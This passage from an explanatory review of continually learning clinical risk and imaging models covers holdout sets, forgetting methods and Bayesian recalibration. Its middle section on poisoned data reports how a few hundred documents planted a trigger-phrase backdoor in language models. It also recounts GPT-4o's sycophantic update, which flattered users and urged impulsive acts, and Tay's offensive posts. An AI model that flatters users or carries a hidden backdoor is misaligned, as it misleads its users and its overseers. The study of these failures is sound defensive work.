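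*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a method that needs weaker assumptions. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly alike except that one group was assigned to treatment. The method requires that nobody can manipulate a score to move it across the threshold. It measures the effect of being assigned to treatment, whether or not the patient received it. The results apply mainly to patients near the threshold, so a study with a threshold of 30% would reveal little about patients whose risk is 50%.

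The most reliable remedy is a *holdout set*, a random group of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate a score. They get the care they would have had without the model, and the developer trains the next version only on their records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that risks drift and that a more accurate score does more good. They prove that avoidable harm then grows at least in proportion to the number of patients if the developer never updates the model or updates it on records the score has affected. With a well-chosen holdout set and frequent enough updates, the harm grows only as the two-thirds power of that number.

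Researchers estimated the best size for a group of pregnant women who would go without a score that helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Among 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a group of 10,271 women and another gave 13,313. They estimated that going without the score would lead to roughly 15 to 30 more cases among 10,271 women, out of about 8,200 cases in the whole population. These figures rest partly on synthetic data.

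A single ward would find this much harder. If it held out 16 of the 160 patients from early treatment, eight would deteriorate instead of four, and the estimated 50% rate of deterioration without early treatment would have a margin of error of about 25 points. Reducing that margin to seven points would take about 200 held-out patients, and about 50 of them would deteriorate when early treatment could have kept them well. Each hospital could hold out fewer patients if hospitals pooled their data, provided their patients were similar enough.

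Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be more unethical not to have a holdout set, because a misleading score then harms everyone who receives it. In the ward example, the bad update harms 40 of every 160 patients. They accept that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, and that such a hospital has to use a worse model. Another, practical problem is that doctors who have learned how the score behaves may apply the same reasoning to patients without one. Having separate staff treat the holdout group would prevent this but complicate the rota.

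A bank can do the equivalent by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants its model would refuse. The bank loses money on those who default, and they are left with a debt they could not afford.

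## Poisoned data and misleading user feedback

Feedback loops can corrupt a model's data unintentionally, but a model that learns in use also takes in data from people who may want to change its behaviour. Gmail's spam filter, for example, learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam, and spammers can open Gmail accounts too. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew the filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate, but does not say whether any succeeded.

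*Data poisoning* means deliberately placing false or misleading data where a model will learn from it. A spammer facing a locked filter can only look for messages that slip past it. If the filter learns from user reports, the spammer can also try to change what it classifies as spam for every user.

In a hospital, the people with this kind of influence are mostly staff. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators can add training data through their ordinary work. The paper presents its attack scenarios as hypothetical projections. The industry still takes the possibility seriously. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) cites guidance from November 2025 in which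 a coalition of more than 400 American healthcare organisations named model poisoning as a threat to medical devices that use AI.

### How far false data can pull an estimate

Suppose a hospital's planning model keeps a running estimate of the average length of stay. After each discharge, it moves the estimate 1% of the way towards that patient's stay. The true average is 5 days. A share *p* of the records are false, and each false record gives a stay *d* days longer than the true average. The estimate then settles, apart from small fluctuations, at

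(1 − *p*) × 5 + *p* × (5 + *d*) = 5 + *pd*.

The long-run error is *p* times *d*. If 2% of the records falsely list a stay of 105 days, *d* is 100 and the estimate settles at about 7 days.

Learning more slowly doesn't reduce this error. The estimate takes about 70 discharges to move halfway to 7 days with steps of 1%, and about 700 with steps of 0.1%, but it ends up in the same place. Collecting more records doesn't help either if the same share of them is false.

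The hospital can limit *d* by capping the influence of each record. If the model treats every stay of more than 15 days as 15, a false record can be at most 10 days above the average, and the false 2% can add no more than 0.2 days to the estimate. But if 3% of patients really do stay for 35 days, the cap takes 20 days off each of their records and lowers the estimate by 0.6 days, even when no records are false.

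Operators can also limit *p*. Bursztein recommends restricting how many examples each user can contribute. If one account files 2,000 of a filter's 10,000 reports, a limit of ten reports per account would cut its share from 20% to about 0.1%, provided the other users file only a few reports each. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts, and Bursztein says similar limits on how often an account may act have helped create a black market in accounts.

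An attacker who can watch the model may do more damage than one who sends the same false value every time. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the damage from an attacker who sees every update and chooses each false item accordingly. They adjust the learning rule to balance this worst case against ordinary accuracy, for example by pulling the estimate towards a default value. They worked out the method for averages and simple linear classifiers, but not for the deep networks that read medical images.

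### How much of Tay's behaviour was learned

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and other messaging services in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay was supposed to get smarter as more people talked to it. Tay soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC article *Tay*. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

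Much of Tay's behaviour probably came from a simple "repeat after me" function that let users make it post whatever they typed, although people often cite Tay as an example of online learning going wrong. Press reports at the time attributed many of its worst messages to this function, and a locked chatbot with the same function would have posted them too. Public Radio Tulsa (2016) also noted that Tay apparently lacked the usual safeguard against repeating words such as "Hitler".

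PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes more of Tay's behavior to learning. According to the case study, the repeated phrases entered Tay's data, and Tay then used similar language with users who had not prompted it. Some offensive replies do seem to have come without a repeat command, but Microsoft had trained Tay on public text before the release, so those replies could have come from the original data. Microsoft declined to tell reporters how the algorithm worked, and the public evidence does not show how much Tay learned from its abusers.

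### Honest votes and a flattering chatbot

OpenAI has given a much fuller account of its own failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

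Neither Tay nor ChatGPT was subject to the rules for medical devices or bank models. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI trained a new fixed version and tested it before release, so under the definitions used here GPT-4o was a versioned model rather than an online learning one.

OpenAI trained the model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

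A small change in the weight given to users' votes can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' votes, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes have 30% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If they have 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training will then favour flattery.

OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it does not blame the votes alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

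OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to showing that they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

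No attacker was involved, and the votes may have been sincere. Limiting each user's influence would have helped little, because many users shared the bias. If every vote leans towards flattery by the same amount *d*, then *p* in the formula is 1 and the error is *d*.

Feedback can also change what a model presents as fact. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred votes from one ordinary user could make small language models state falsehoods while barely changing their general test scores. Those votes made up about a tenth of the feedback in the experiments.

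### Small amounts of poison, and locked models

In the length-of-stay example, honest records dilute the false ones, but this does not always happen with large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to their training data to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a certain phrase, and the intended behaviour was to produce gibberish.

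The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The formula, which implies that such a tiny share should have almost no effect, assumes that honest data pulls the estimate back. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they probably do little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds to requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

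They tested only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the safety training that a commercial model normally goes through afterwards. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

For health care, Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough for an attack, and that attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time. One of their hypothetical cases has 250 poisoned images in a dataset of a million. Souly and colleagues trained only text models, so it is less certain that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as an imaging dataset grows. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes a study in which small amounts of medical misinformation in the training data increased harmful outputs, though the corrupted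 models could still do well on common benchmarks.

These attacks work on models that are later locked, because the poison enters through the original training data. Locking the weights preserves the backdoor and rules out further clean training that might have weakened it. But locking also shortens the time outsiders have to influence the weights. They can influence a locked model only until training ends, a versioned model each time the developer collects data for a new version, and a continuously learning model for as long as it is in use.

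Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that continual learning could make a safe model unsafe, either because malicious users poison it or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. They describe this as a future risk, since the weights of current language models mostly stay fixed during use.

### Defences for incoming data

Checking where data came from is the most direct defence. A hospital can refuse records from unknown sources and log who entered or changed each one. This keeps out strangers but not an employee authorised to add records. Outsiders may also be able to change the content of a reputable source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. After an attack, the log helps the developer find everything that came from the same source.

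Limits on each contributor's influence work best against large numbers of false reports. They are weaker against backdoors if the developer sets them as percentages. A contributor allowed to supply 0.1% of a dataset of a million images can add 1,000 images, twice the upper figure Abtahi and colleagues give for a successful attack. A limit on the number of records would be safer, but it might prevent a large hospital from contributing all its genuine cases.

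A delay before new data reaches the model gives people time to correct records, investigate complaints and notice odd patterns. A model that updates after every patient has no such delay unless its operator holds the cases in a queue. The right length for the delay is hard to determine. OpenAI recognised its model's flattery after about two days of monitoring the full release, but that problem was easy for users to see. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning in health care would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, partly because privacy laws make it harder to compare records across patients and institutions. If a hospital held its data for that long, its model would always be learning from cases at least six months old.

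Before releasing a new version, a developer can run it on a fixed test set kept free of incoming data. Bursztein recommends a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly. He also suggests running the new and old versions on the same traffic to see how much has changed. How large a drop in test performance should block a release is a separate statistical question. Even a strict test can find only the faults it covers, so it will miss a backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger.

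Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model with its two previous versions and with other vendors' models, and asking radiologists to review the cases where the models disagree. Nobody has validated this in clinical use as a way to detect poisoned data. Real improvements to the model would also cause disagreements, so the radiologists might have a lot to review.

If a bad version gets through, the developer can return to an earlier one. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, which quickly reduced the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI had a distinct earlier version to restore, but the operator of a continuously learning model would need to have saved regular copies of the model's weights.

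Rollback is harder when the poisoning is gradual. If a hospital updates its model every month and discovers that false records have been entering its training data for nine months, it may have to go back nine versions to find a clean one, and that version won't have been adjusted for nine months of drift. The hospital also has to remove the false records from its database, or the next update will bring the fault back.

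## Continual learning methods for medical imaging and clinical prediction

An update can do harm even when all the new data are correct. Suppose a vendor trains a classifier on chest scans from Hospital 1 to detect COVID-19, then tunes it on scans from Hospital 2, which has a different scanner. Tuning adjusts the weights to reduce errors on Hospital 2's scans, without checking whether the changes cause errors on Hospital 1's. Because both hospitals use the same weights, the classifier can improve at Hospital 2 while getting much worse at Hospital 1. Computer scientists call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

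Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Stable-Drift* with CT scans from two real hospitals. They trained two image models, a Swin Transformer and a ResNet50, on 1,230 patients from Hospital 1 and then tuned them on 1,998 patients from Hospital 2. The table gives the percentage of test patients that each model classified correctly. For the last two rows, the researchers mixed some of Hospital 1's scans into the tuning data.

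| Training | Swin, Hospital 1 | Swin, Hospital 2 | ResNet, Hospital 1 | ResNet, Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 only | 94.2 | 88.2 | 93.2 | 88.7 |
| Then Hospital 2 alone | 51.8 | 95.3 | 71.6 | 69.9 |
| Then Hospital 2 plus random old scans | 92.2 | 90.7 | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| Then Hospital 2 plus selected old scans | 92.5 | 93.8 | 88.1 | 89.3 |

Tuning on Hospital 2 alone cut the Swin model's accuracy at Hospital 1 from 94% to 52%. About 60% of Hospital 1's test patients had COVID-19, so calling everyone positive would have been more accurate. Accuracy is also a poor guide at Hospital 2, where only 12% of test patients had the disease. The untuned Swin model scored 88.2% there, the same as a model that called everyone negative. Forgetting alone can't explain why the ResNet model got worse even at the hospital it was tuned on, while its accuracy on individual scan slices rose from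 83% to 90%.

The simplest remedy is to retrain on both hospitals' scans together. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, note that forgetting does not occur when training mixes data from all the tasks. A vendor that still has all its old data and can afford to retrain on it may not need anything more elaborate. *Continual learning* methods are for vendors that have lost the right to use the old data, never held it in one place, or can't afford full retraining.

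Most of these continual learning methods don't require a model to change during use, so a developer can use them just as well to produce versioned models.

### Replaying old cases

The last two rows of the table use *replay*. The developer keeps a sample of old labeled cases, starts from the current model, and mixes the stored cases into each batch of new training data. Errors on Hospital 1's scans then count toward the training loss.

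Theofilou and colleagues kept 30,000 of Hospital 1's 331,069 training slices, half of them from COVID-19 patients. During tuning, each image was equally likely to come from these stored slices or from Hospital 2. A random sample was enough to bring the Swin model back to 92% at Hospital 1.

They also tried to choose the most useful slices by tuning a throwaway copy of the model on Hospital 2 and measuring how far its internal representation of each old slice moved. They kept the 30 slices per patient that moved most. At Hospital 1, this improved the Swin model's accuracy over random replay by the equivalent of less than one patient in a test set of 281. It helped the ResNet model much more, adding ten percentage points at Hospital 2.

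Replay needs patient data that a vendor may have no right to keep. *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes replay as widely considered the most effective approach, but notes that privacy rules or memory limits can prevent storage. Keeping only a tenth of the slices does little for privacy, because at 30 slices per patient, a store of 30,000 holds images of close to 1,000 of the 1,230 patients. To choose the slices by this method, the developer must also still have the entire old training set when the new data arrive.

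Some developers store substitutes for real images. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes methods that keep either prototypes, which summarise a class of images in the model's internal representation, or synthetic images that the model has learned to generate. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of 705 studies, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) point out that stored examples, real or synthetic, only protect a model from forgetting what they cover. If the store contains no example of a rare tumour, replay does not directly train the model to keep recognising that tumour.

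### Penalising changes to important weights

A developer can also protect old knowledge without keeping any scans. *Elastic weight consolidation*, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, lets training change the weights that mattered little at Hospital 1 but makes it costly to change the ones that mattered a lot. During tuning on Hospital 2, it minimises

L(θ) = L₂(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

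- θ stands for all the model's weights, and θᵢ is one of them.
- L₂(θ) is the ordinary training error on Hospital 2's scans.
- θᵢ\* is the value that weight had after training on Hospital 1.
- Fᵢ is the weight's importance at Hospital 1. To estimate it, the developer works out how sharply the log of the probability the model gives to the right answer changes when the weight moves slightly. The developer squares that number and averages it over Hospital 1's scans.
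- λ sets how much the old hospital counts compared with the new one.
- Σᵢ adds up the penalties for all the weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. Suppose a weight was 0.30 after training at Hospital 1, and the best value for Hospital 2 is 0.50. If the error at Hospital 2 is (θ − 0.50)²/2 and λ is 1, the best compromise is θ = (0.50 + 0.30F)/(1 + F). An important weight with F = 4 moves only to 0.34, while an unimportant one with F = 0.25 moves to 0.46.

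With elastic weight consolidation, the developer has to store two numbers per weight, its old value and its importance, and no patient records. The penalty for changing a weight must vary with its importance. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues put the same penalty on every weight, a network learning to classify scrambled images of handwritten digits could not learn new tasks properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned a long series of them with only modest increases in error. The method also let a game-playing system learn several Atari games in turn, whereas with ordinary training it never learned more than one. However, other techniques also helped that system, including short-term replay and a few weights reserved for each game.

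*Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) applied the same formula to medical models moving from one dataset to another. *Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) varied each weight's protection according to whether it handles visual, spatial or medical information. It reports reducing forgetting by up to 17.58% on five imaging datasets.

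The penalty is an approximation. It treats each weight's importance separately, although weights work in combination, and it measures importance at the old values, so it becomes less reliable as the weights move away from them. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers two tasks and that researchers have questioned whether the penalty suits longer sequences. The developer must also choose a λ high enough to limit forgetting but low enough to let the model learn.

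### Separate modules and protected parts

In another approach, the vendor freezes the model that works at Hospital 1 and trains a small extra module on Hospital 2's scans. When a scan arrives, the software checks which hospital it came from and switches on the matching module. Hospital 1's results can't change because the weights that produce them are frozen.

The vendor then has to store and test a module for every site, and nothing the model learns at Hospital 2 benefits Hospital 1. The software must also pick the right module, which is easy when each module is for one hospital but much harder when each is for one disease, because the doctor may still be trying to diagnose the disease.

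Training only a few weights doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Gao (2025), in *MedPEFT-CL*, taught a model with 150 million parameters to outline structures in one kind of medical image after another. Tuning the whole model on each task in turn lowered its performance on earlier tasks by an average of 15% from its best. Training only small add-on modules, with no other protection against forgetting, lowered it by 20%.

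The choice of which weights to train also affects how much a model learns and forgets. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) studied networks that outline structures in gynaecological images by compressing each image through a narrow middle section and then expanding it again. Updating only the layers near the middle largely preserved performance on earlier tasks, but the model learned little about the new one. Updating more of the network improved performance on the new task but sharply increased forgetting. Using different learning rates for different parts of the network substantially reduced this forgetting.

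A developer can also freeze parts of a single network so that later training doesn't change them. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in Alcmaeon, a model trained on more than 425,000 brain MRI volumes and maps derived from them. Alcmaeon is a *foundation model*, a large model that learns from broad data so that developers can adapt it to many uses. It learned by reconstructing scans, so it needed no diagnoses. After each stage of training, the researchers ranked its internal modules by how active they were and how strongly the error depended on them. They froze the top-ranked modules and left the rest trainable.

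Alcmaeon trained first on scans of mostly healthy people from the UK Biobank, then on scans of healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and finally brain tumours. The tumours distort the anatomy, and training on them caused the most forgetting. The researchers scored how closely reconstructed scans matched the originals in decibels, where ten more decibels means a tenth of the squared error. After the tumour stage, the version with frozen modules scored 25.6 decibels on the healthy ageing scans, and a version with elastic weight consolidation scored 10.1.

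On the study's overall measure of forgetting, the version with frozen modules lost 0.03 decibels. Plain tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, lost 5.9, and elastic weight consolidation did worse, losing 10.2. This is very different from the results on handwritten digits, so a vendor would be unwise to assume that elastic weight consolidation will reduce forgetting on the vendor's own data.

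Freezing modules also had drawbacks. On a measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the version with frozen modules averaged 0.81, compared with about 0.83 for the other two. When the researchers began with pairs of images and then switched to single ones, the frozen version's average fell to 0.62, while the others stayed at 0.80 or above. The frozen share of the network also grows with every stage, which leaves less room for later learning. These scores measure how well Alcmaeon rebuilds scans, so a drop in them need not mean an equal drop in diagnostic accuracy.

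### Learning from the old model's answers

In *distillation*, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model and runs Hospital 2's scans through it. The developer then trains the new model to match both the true labels and the old model's outputs. This does not require data from the earlier patients.

Suppose the old model gives a scan from Hospital 2 an 80% chance of showing COVID-19, but the patient does not have it. If the label and the old model's prediction count equally, distillation pulls the new model towards 40%. If the old model was wrong because it had never seen scans from this scanner, the new model inherits half of its error. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that distillation can pass on the old model's errors and omissions along with its useful behaviour. Distillation also uses the old model's predictions only on new scans, which may not reflect everything the model learned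 from Hospital 1's scans.

*Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection* suggests that the best method depends on the task. Replay does well at classifying images, but distillation may be better for locating objects in them.

### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Gao tested all these approaches on three sequences of tasks. The longest had ten datasets, in this order: colon polyps, chest X-rays, more polyps, breast ultrasound, polyps again, skin lesions, polyps, heart ultrasound, polyps, and diabetic foot ulcers. The score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 100%. Forgetting is the average percentage drop from a model's best score on each earlier task to its score at the end of the sequence.

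| Method | How it protects old tasks | Average Dice (%) | Forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | No protection | 67.7 | 15.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Distillation | 70.9 | 11.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalty | 71.4 | 10.7 |
| Progressive networks | New module for each task | 73.1 | 7.9 |
| PackNet | Reserved weights | 74.2 | 8.3 |
| Dark Experience Replay | Replay and distillation | 74.6 | 6.6 |
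| MoE-Adapters | Several small modules | 75.8 | 5.1 |
| MedPEFT-CL | Modules, replay and penalty | 78.8 | 1.9 |

Averaged over all three sequences, Gao's own method, MedPEFT-CL, came close to the 81.0% that separate models reached when each learned a single task. It depended heavily on storing the hardest 15% of each task's training images and replaying them later. Adding a penalty to the small modules cut forgetting from 20.3% to 14.0%, adding replay cut it to 6.6%, and using the penalty and replay to guide each other cut it to 1.9%. Forgetting was 11.3% in one configuration that stored only 5% of the images, but that configuration also replayed fewer images and used a weaker penalty. A hospital that can't keep old images should expect much more forgetting than 1.9%.

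MedPEFT-CL also learned some tasks less well. After the ten-task sequence, it had a Dice score of 64% on the seventh dataset, a small set of polyp images. A separate model scored 76%, and even elastic weight consolidation scored 68%.

The exact ranking may be wrong. Gao compared nine configurations of MedPEFT-CL on these same sequences and reported one of the best, which probably overstates its performance. Progressive networks lost 7.9%, which is puzzling because they freeze old modules and should forget nothing as long as each image goes to the right module. The older methods may be capable of more than this comparison suggests.

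### Adapting to new scans without labels

All the methods described so far need labels from the new hospital, which take time to collect. *Test-time adaptation* needs no labels, so it can start as soon as the new scans arrive. It changes the model during use, usually without human review.

A simple version corrects for differences in brightness and contrast. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data. If Hospital 2's scanner produces brighter images, the software can recalculate those averages from the latest batch of scans. But this may also remove real differences between the hospitals' patients. If 60% of Hospital 1's scans were positive and only 10% of Hospital 2's are, the averages should differ even if the scanners are identical. A patient's result can also depend on which other scans are in the batch, so the same scan may get different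 answers on different days.

Another version adjusts some of the weights to make the model more confident. If the model gives a scan a 60% chance of COVID-19, the software changes the weights to move that figure further from 50%, perhaps to 90%. This helps if the original prediction was right, but otherwise it makes the model more confident in a mistake, with no label to reveal it. Repeating the process can make errors worse, since each adjustment starts from the last. The operator can limit this by resetting the model after every batch, but the model then loses anything useful it learned from earlier batches.

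Test-time adaptation also complicates validation. Phuntsho and colleagues consider it legitimate if developers report it openly, but they point out that a hospital no longer provides an independent test of a model that has adapted to its scans.

### Benchmark tasks and real change

Hospitals rarely switch entirely from one task to another, such as from examining polyps to reading chest X-rays, as these experiments do. In a single year, a hospital might replace one of its three scanners, see the age of its patients slowly rise and adopt a new definition of a disease, with nothing in the data to mark the start of a new task.

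Phuntsho and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2026 on adapting medical imaging foundation models and found that the direct evidence on continual adaptation comes mostly from ordered benchmark tasks rather than clinical change over time. In their view, experiments like Gao's show that a model can retain old tasks in a controlled sequence, but not that it keeps its calibration, its sensitivity for particular patient groups or its validated behaviour as a real hospital changes.

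The wider literature in the review has similar gaps. Of its 705 studies of adaptation, 173 had confirmed tests on independent outside data, and only ten reported on calibration or uncertainty. Phuntsho and colleagues rated none as strong evidence. The lack of calibration reporting matters for continual learning because frozen clinical models often lose calibration before they lose the ability to rank patients, so a method could pass every benchmark above and still give doctors increasingly misleading probabilities.

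Updating more of a model does not always improve its performance. The review describes a comparison using RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images. Freezing RETFound and training only a simple classifier on its output gave an AUROC of 0.93, while tuning part of RETFound itself gave 0.87. On an outside dataset, the AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.60, respectively.

### Updating a risk model as patients arrive

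Models that predict risk from a patient's records can be much smaller than imaging networks, which makes learning from one patient at a time more practical. The developer can leave the original model alone and update only a thin layer on top that corrects its predictions. In *logistic recalibration*, which *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* sets out, that layer has two parameters:

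log-odds of corrected risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of original risk

The log-odds of a risk *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the original model is perfectly calibrated, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A negative *a* lowers every patient's predicted risk, and a *b* below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. As long as *b* is positive, their ranking by predicted risk stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

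A Bayesian version tracks the uncertainty in *a* and *b*. It starts with a *prior*, a range of plausible values for each. After every outcome, it gives more weight to the values that made that outcome more likely, and the result becomes the prior for the next patient.

Suppose only *a* is uncertain in the deterioration model from the start, with a best guess of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a patient with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorates, the best guess for *a* rises to about 0.19, and the predicted risk for the next patient with the same readings is 23%. If the first patient had stayed well, it would have been 19%. After 100 such patients whose outcomes matched the predictions, *a* is much less uncertain, and another deterioration would raise the predicted risk only from 20% to 20.6%. The learning rule in the earlier example had a fixed step size, so it would adjust the model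 as much after the thousandth patient as after the first.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived elastic weight consolidation by treating what a network learned from old data as the prior for new data. The method's penalty for changing the network's weights approximates this prior, because the full calculation is impossible for a large network.

In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) worked out what this kind of updating can guarantee. The study, which appeared in a medical informatics journal in January 2022, came out of a joint project between the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes the project as an effort to let algorithms evolve "continuously and safely".

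Feng and colleagues score each prediction by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. They then define two kinds of regret. *Type I regret* measures the harm from updating. It is how much higher the updated model's average loss is than the original's, or zero if it is not higher. *Type II regret* measures the harm from updating too little. It is how much worse the updated model does than the best series of corrections chosen with hindsight. A locked model has no Type I regret, but its Type II regret may be large.

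For Bayesian updating, they proved that Type I regret is at most a constant multiple of

(*d*/*T*) × log(1 + *T*/*d*)

where *d* is the number of parameters in the correcting layer and *T* is the number of patients. With two parameters, going from 500 patients to 5,000 makes this about seven times smaller. With 500 patients, going from two parameters to twelve makes it about four times larger. So the guarantee is useful for a thin layer and almost meaningless for a network with millions of weights. It holds however the patients change, even if an adversary picks the data. The developer can tighten it by choosing a narrower prior, which makes the model learn more slowly.

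Ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that the right correction never changes, so it adapts more slowly as patients accumulate. Feng and colleagues also tested a variant that allows a small chance, before each patient, that the right correction has just changed. This variant stays responsive but is more sensitive to noise, and part of its Type I limit does not shrink as the number of patients grows. The two versions performed about equally well in most of their tests, and Feng and colleagues recommend the simpler one for most settings.

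Besides recalibration, the study tested a fuller revision, in which the layer combines the original model with a second model that is continually retrained. The second model starts with no influence and gains influence only if it predicts well. In one simulation, the researchers deliberately weakened the second model by retraining it on only the latest 30 patients. The combined predictions got worse at first, then recovered as the layer reduced the second model's influence.

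The experiments used records of 108,002 admissions to UCSF hospitals between 2012 and 2020 to predict which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Calibration error here is an index on which 0 means perfect calibration.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, locked | 0.904 | 1.53 |
| Bayesian recalibration | 0.906 | 0.69 |
| Retraining alone | 0.924 | 0.66 |
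| Bayesian combination of original and retrained models | 0.924 | 0.43 |

Recalibration more than halved the calibration error. Retraining produced the gain in AUROC, and the Bayesian layer then improved the retrained model's calibration. However, the locked model was a weak baseline. It was trained on only 2,500 admissions, 92 of them with COPD, so it had plenty of room to improve even if nothing at the hospitals had changed.

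The guarantee also omits much of what a hospital would care about. It covers average log loss over the whole period, so the updated model can be worse than the original for a while, especially early on. It does not cover sensitivity at a particular threshold, and it does not hold for each group of patients unless each has its own updater. In a simulation where one group made up 20% of patients, giving the layer separate terms for each group reduced the smaller group's calibration error from 0.59 to 0.50 but raised the larger group's from 0.18 to 0.23.

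Above all, the method assumes that the recorded outcomes are the right ones to learn from, so the guarantee can hold even while a feedback loop suppresses the alerts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using holdout sets and causal methods, and waiting for missed diagnoses to come to light before learning from a case.

Later work from the same project studied how to reuse test data safely when a developer makes many changes in a row, which is more a testing problem than a learning one. Other researchers have updated models in larger steps. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the team checked the calibration of COVID-19 survival models on the latest 2,000 patients each time another 500 arrived. They updated the models only when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points.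 They chose logistic recalibration over fuller retraining partly because it needs fewer patients.

### Tests in live care

None of these experiments let a model keep learning while it guided patient care. Theofilou et al., Gao et al. and Mamalakis et al. used stored images, and Feng et al. replayed old admissions in order.

The clearest prospective example in Phuntsho and colleagues' review is EAGLE, which uses pathology slides of lung cancers to predict whether they carry a mutation in the EGFR gene. Its developers adapted a foundation model, then ran it in real time on 197 new samples without showing the results to doctors. The AUROC was 0.89, slightly higher than in earlier tests. The developers had finished adapting the model before the trial began, so the trial showed that a tuned model can remain accurate on future patients but did not test one that continues to learn.

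A hospital could run a similar silent trial with a locked model and a learning model side by side, scoring every patient with both before the outcome was known. This would expose the learning model to late diagnoses, missing inputs and unannounced software changes, which researchers can easily leave out when they replay old records. Silent predictions do not change anyone's treatment, so the trial would not test the feedback loop in which a model's predictions affect the outcomes it learns from. To test that, the hospital would have to let doctors see the predictions while the model was still learning from the results.

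## Testing a long series of updates

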